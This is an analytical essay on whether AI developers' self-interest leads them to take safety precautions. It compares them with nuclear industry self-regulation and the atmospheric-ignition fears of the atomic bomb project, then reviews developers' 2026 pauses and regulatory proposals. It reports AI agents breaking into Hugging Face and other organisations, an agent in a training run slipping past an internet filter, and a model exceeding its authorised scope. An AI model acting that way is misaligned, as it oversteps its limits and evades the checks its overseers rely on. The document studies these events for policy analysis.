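According to a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna summarise, General Public Utilities' shares fell 45.5% relative to the market in March and April, and other power companies' shares fell too. The average fall was 12% for 34 companies with nuclear plants and 6.6% for 30 without them. A nuclear accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 was mostly Exxon's problem, and its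 competitors' shares hardly moved.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators' own stake in avoiding accidents had not been enough to make them adopt good safety practices. In 1977, a valve of the kind that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck at a plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake before they recovered. Passing on that lesson would have cost almost nothing, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island heard it. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees describes the industry's safety practices before 1979 as appalling.

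Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, U.S. nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law required it, and the companies paid for it. INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators, who know which shortcuts to look for. It also circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes so each plant can learn from the others.

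INPO grades the plants but keeps the grades from the public. In Rees's account, much of its power came from a yearly meeting at which the industry's chief executives saw one another's results. An executive with a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. They had good reason to press him and knew the work well enough to reject weak excuses.

Financial incentives strengthened this pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, describes the companies as one another's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that refused to join would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

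INPO also had the backing of a government regulator. INPO could not fine a company or close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could do both. Rees argues that the threat of NRC action was essential to INPO's influence, and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty in the control room. The other companies' disapproval had much more effect once the plant was earning nothing. INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the chief executive retired early.

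INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's because both changed after the same accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the meltdown prompted more rules and stricter enforcement. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits both the NRC's reforms and the industry's own. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC of favouring the industry and finds that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. If this criticism is fair, INPO may deserve more of the credit, but it has always operated alongside a regulator that could shut a plant.

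Unlike companies in most industries, the power companies also faced little competition. Most were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a company that spent more on safety or closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. The commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO, but oil companies compete with one another and have more to hide from a rival's engineers.

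### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 physicists working towards an American atomic bomb considered an accident that, unlike these, might have wiped out humanity, including the people in charge. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. One of the participants says in a recollection on Web of Stories that Compton took the danger so seriously that it became one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

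The physicists could check this fear by calculation. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it, mostly as radiation. If it loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, assumed that nitrogen fused more readily than anyone expected and found that the losses would still exceed the gains. They also considered reactions in steam from the oceans, which they judged less dangerous. Their surviving report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, but physicists had worked through the problem before the test. In the report, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they noted a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

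The best-known figure in the story is probably not a real estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculation put it slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of that. It also quotes Compton saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

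Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, wrote that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Later, in 2000, he told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look reckless.

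Bethe seems to have grown more confident over time that ignition wouldn't happen. In 1946, he called the public's concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Thirty years later he wrote that it was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 1982 he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", Nautilus reports.

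If Compton did accept a risk of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. Kent calculates that to match ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the annual risk of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion, even without counting future generations. Compton's limit was three billion times higher. Wartime might justify some extra risk, but hardly anyone outside the project knew there was a decision to make.

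A later case also suggests that sharing the danger doesn't ensure a sensible limit. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Wit Busza and other physicists reviewed the danger and considered their theoretical arguments against it conclusive. They also used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the risk, which under one set of assumptions was about 1 in 10,000. The true risk could have been zero, but this was a very weak guarantee, and the physicists, who would have died with everyone else, still described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

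The bomb project still supports the claim that people will check for a danger that could kill them. The physicists did so although no mandate or regulator required it. But the check took only a few people's time and did not delay the bomb. Nobody knows what the project's leaders would have done if the physicists had found a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and the only remedy had been to stop.

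### Which of these conditions AI development meets

The size of the potential loss does not explain which precautions people took. Cayne had a billion dollars at risk and BP had far more, yet neither took precautions like those the power companies adopted after 1979. The power companies had seen an accident that frightened them but did not put them out of business, and they knew which practices would make another less likely.

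AI developers meet the first of these conditions in part. The attack on Hugging Face was visible, did limited damage and had an identifiable cause. But developers can learn from it only about misalignment that shows itself. Nobody has a test for hidden misalignment as reliable as an INPO inspector's review of a control room or a drilling contractor's test of cement. Nor has anyone shown by calculation that a capable AI system can't escape control, as physicists did for the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

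The leaders of AI companies have one advantage over the bank chiefs, because several have said publicly that they think a catastrophe is possible. BP's case shows that knowing the danger may not be enough, since any oil company knows that wells can blow out. Someone also has to weigh the danger against the cost of each precaution when skipping it would save a day.

An AI accident could also hurt the whole industry, as Anthropic warned its investors. Developers therefore have a reason to watch one another, but a weaker one than the power companies had. A developer whose rival has an accident might face tighter regulation, but it might also gain the rival's customers.

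AI developers face even less of the outside pressure that supported INPO. They don't depend on insurers who could insist on inspections, and the White House Accord provides for outside auditors but no penalties. The largest difference is competition, since an AI developer that holds back a model can lose customers to rivals, as a local power monopoly could not.

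## What AI developers did when misalignment hurt them

In the summer of 2026, AI developers' own systems began to do damage that outsiders could see, and several developers slowed parts of their work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins between 30 July and 18 September. No law required these companies to slow down, so 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of whether developers' own losses make them careful.

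At least three motives could explain how AI developers responded when misalignment hurt them. A developer may want to avoid direct damage from its systems, such as lost research or, at the extreme, a catastrophe. It may want to protect its reputation. Or it may expect an investigation, a lawsuit or a new law. All three motives are self-interested, but only the first gives a developer much reason to look for hidden misalignment.

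| Motive | When the developer acts | Which faults it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct self-protection | When its staff find a danger, even if no outsider would know | Any fault its leaders believe in, including hidden ones |
| Reputation | After publicity | Faults that journalists, customers or recruits can see |
| Expected law or liability | When an inquiry, lawsuit or bill looks likely | Faults that officials or courts might examine |

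The test is biased because outsiders mostly hear about the precautions that companies choose to publicise. If a developer quietly cancelled a dangerous training run, outsiders might never find out. The most useful evidence is therefore a costly precaution that became public for some other reason, or a company's response to a fault that nobody outside knew about.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

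On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Staff used the time to secure its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The largest planned training run stayed on hold, while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

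OpenAI gave two reasons for its slowdown: the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be a critical cybersecurity risk. The second reason fits direct self-protection, because OpenAI found the signs in its own tests of an unreleased model. But the attack was already public, and about a week earlier US senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they stop developing AI. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before the letter.

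The hold on the largest run was brief. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. This is good evidence for direct self-protection, since the agent apparently harmed nobody and outsiders might never have noticed. However, the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents OpenAI had disclosed only hours before, in which its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

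OpenAI has not quantified its losses from the September pause. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in an essay on 30 November, OpenAI described a "real competitive cost" and said it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. If so, OpenAI did not make its restraint conditional on rivals doing the same.

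On 28 September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt that something was off.

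So OpenAI appears to have become more willing to act on its own staff's doubts. But a model that goes beyond its instructions would also upset customers, who might lose data or money. The decision to hold the model back therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a fault that customers couldn't see.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its staff had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

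Anthropic took a larger step in the autumn. In the 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced new voluntary measures and proposed legislation. The main voluntary measure was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic would move pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

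Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to restrict its most sensitive models to tightly controlled computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied in January.

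*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that the date moved. But the same critic found that Anthropic had told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining a model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, and Anthropic had decided on it at least a month before Amodei publicised it.

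According to Tech Trenches, however, the reason given in the prospectus was to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic would lose some of its most valuable property in a theft whether or not the model was aligned. Amodei gives alignment as a second reason in his essay, and outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic would have waited if alignment had been the only reason.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve at the old pace. The smaller projects will recover some of that progress, and Anthropic hasn't published a financial cost.

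Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, which added roughly $260 billion to its value. But according to Tech Trenches, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution.

### The 14-day wait

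Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff could still use it for safety and security work once they had judged it safe for internal use. The pause is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. They would not have that time under full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without human involvement.

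Going without a new model for 14 days slows research much less than stopping research for 14 days, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% more productive, they lose about 1.4 days of progress in a 14-day delay and nine days in a 90-day delay.

Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same. It fits Gan's finding that a company in a race should wait much less when acting alone than under a common rule. But Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he may lengthen the wait.

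### Faults that outsiders had not heard about

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking ability, guessing a password in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. There is no public evidence that Google paused anything in the four months between the break-ins and the disclosure.

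OpenAI resumed its security tests only three days after its agents caused the outage of 4 July, but it paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Publicity could explain the difference, but the attack was also more serious, and by then OpenAI's leaders knew how the agents had been communicating.

California's lawsuit could allow a better comparison by revealing records of the 80 or more alleged losses of control. Researchers could then compare what OpenAI did after the 27 it had made public with what it did after the rest. If the repairs were equally costly in both groups, that would be strong evidence for direct self-protection.

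### A withdrawn promise and continued releases

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models predict this behavior for a company that expects its rivals to continue development.

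Yet nine months later Amodei announced a six-week delay and said that the leading companies were usually only months apart. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than its weakened policy required, which makes the removed promise a poor guide to what the company did next. But six weeks is short enough that Anthropic could wait without falling far behind.

Not every developer agreed that the industry should slow down. In September Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary, though he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position is close to the claim that developers will protect themselves without a common rule.

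AI developers kept releasing new models after the calls to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic did hold back some newer models from general release until it could detect misuse better.

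These releases don't contradict what the companies had promised. Altman wrote on 14 September that a slower pace did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). A Bulgarian report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, attributes the same position to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers postponed training models that customers hadn't seen yet but mostly kept selling the ones that were ready, which suggests they accept delays to future products more readily than lost sales.

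### Laws, elections and share sales

Developers' behavior in 2026 can't show what they would do without mandates, because they already faced some. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

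None of these laws limits the speed of development, and the fines under SB 53 are small, at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The duty to report probably matters more, because a developer that has to report serious incidents can't count on keeping them secret. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy separate. That suggests the law did not determine the company's real plans, though he takes it mainly as a sign that companies can satisfy such laws on paper.

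Developers also had reason to expect more regulation. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the companies knew about the inquiry then, it could have influenced every pause that followed.

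Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Amodei's essay appeared as Democrats, who were more willing than Republicans to regulate AI, prepared to take control of Congress in January. Anthropic had disclosed its training delay on 26 October, before the election of 3 November, so the election result can't have caused the delay, though it may have shaped the essay.

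Public alarm grew at the same time. On 9 September Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to help build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed with much of what Coxon said and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Their comments drew more than 150 million views, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian report relaying Bloomberg. The same week Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped rivals would follow.

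OpenAI was also short of computing power that week. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused because of the shortage, but it could use the idle training chips to serve customers, which lowered C in the adoption condition.

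OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to look responsible as well as to grow fast. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly coincided with product launches and fundraising. This is weak evidence that the warnings were a sales tactic, because when a company releases a model or raises money every few weeks, almost any date will be close to one of those events.

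Rivals' pauses may also have made delaying easier, since a company falls less far behind when its competitors slow down too. This can't fully explain Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic stuck to it while Google was releasing one model after another.

Nearly every step that required a sacrifice from developers came after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack. The clearest exception is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's main concern was that people would use Mythos to attack computer systems, so it made this large sacrifice more to prevent harm to others than to address misalignment.

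This timing fits the reputation motive, though the expectation of new laws could explain it nearly as well. Direct self-protection may still have contributed, because models became more capable in the same months and a frightening failure occurred, which would have worried developers even if no one outside had known. The best evidence that self-protection contributed is the pause after 20 September and the delay in the October prospectus.

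### Why developers ask for binding rules

Anthropic's requests for regulation grew stronger over time. In June 2025 Amodei proposed a national duty to disclose safety testing. Companies already published such information, but he argued that their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block a dangerous model.

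In November he proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and officials can block those with unacceptable risks.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
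5. Officials can stop the training or release of models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold of ability. The company proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, notes that the essay names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits.

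OpenAI's proposal therefore asks for shared standards rather than a mandate. The company's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further, calling for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use.

A developer's request for a rule that binds itself makes sense if pressure from rivals keeps it from being as safe as it wants to be. If its own stake were enough, it would not need the rule. In its essay, OpenAI argues for standards that avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, described colleagues who felt trapped by the same fear of less conscientious rivals.

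A 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, Tech Trenches reports. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said those rules included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

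Within days an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the part about state laws. In November Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that a federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Tech Trenches treats the private draft as the better guide to what Anthropic wants, but the company may have drafted what it thought a Republican Congress might pass. Either way, Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker law than the one Amodei described six weeks later.

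### Whether such rules would protect incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believed in the danger from AI.

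People can sincerely propose rules that also suit them. If testing, auditing and hosting evaluators cost each developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 20% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the company winning the race, which was then preparing to sell shares, should set the pace.

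Anthropic responds partly through the design of its proposed rules. Its June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt, but the burden would fall on a challenger just as it became large enough to compete with the leaders.

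The waiting period could instead hurt the leading companies. They would have to wait before using their best models for research, while companies further behind might catch up using models too weak to trigger the rule. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to ask for such a waiting period, though this depends heavily on where the agency set the threshold.

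Amodei has also called the belief that regulation entrenches large companies too simple, according to Sama News' *رئيس أنثروبيك يدعو لضوابط تنظيمية على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report. He argues that AI already concentrates power in whoever has the most chips and computing capacity, and that Anthropic's proposals would limit some of the large companies' privileges while leaving smaller ones more room. Economist Alex Tabarrok's defence, as UA.News summarises it, is that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. But Anthropic had been promoting the leaked draft in private, which weakens his point.

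A rule can protect incumbents and still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, two racing companies are less likely to cause a catastrophe than three, so keeping out a challenger could make everyone safer, though it would leave more power with fewer companies. Other critics think Amodei's rules would restrain the incumbents too little. Common Dreams reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would stop everyone, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from building it.
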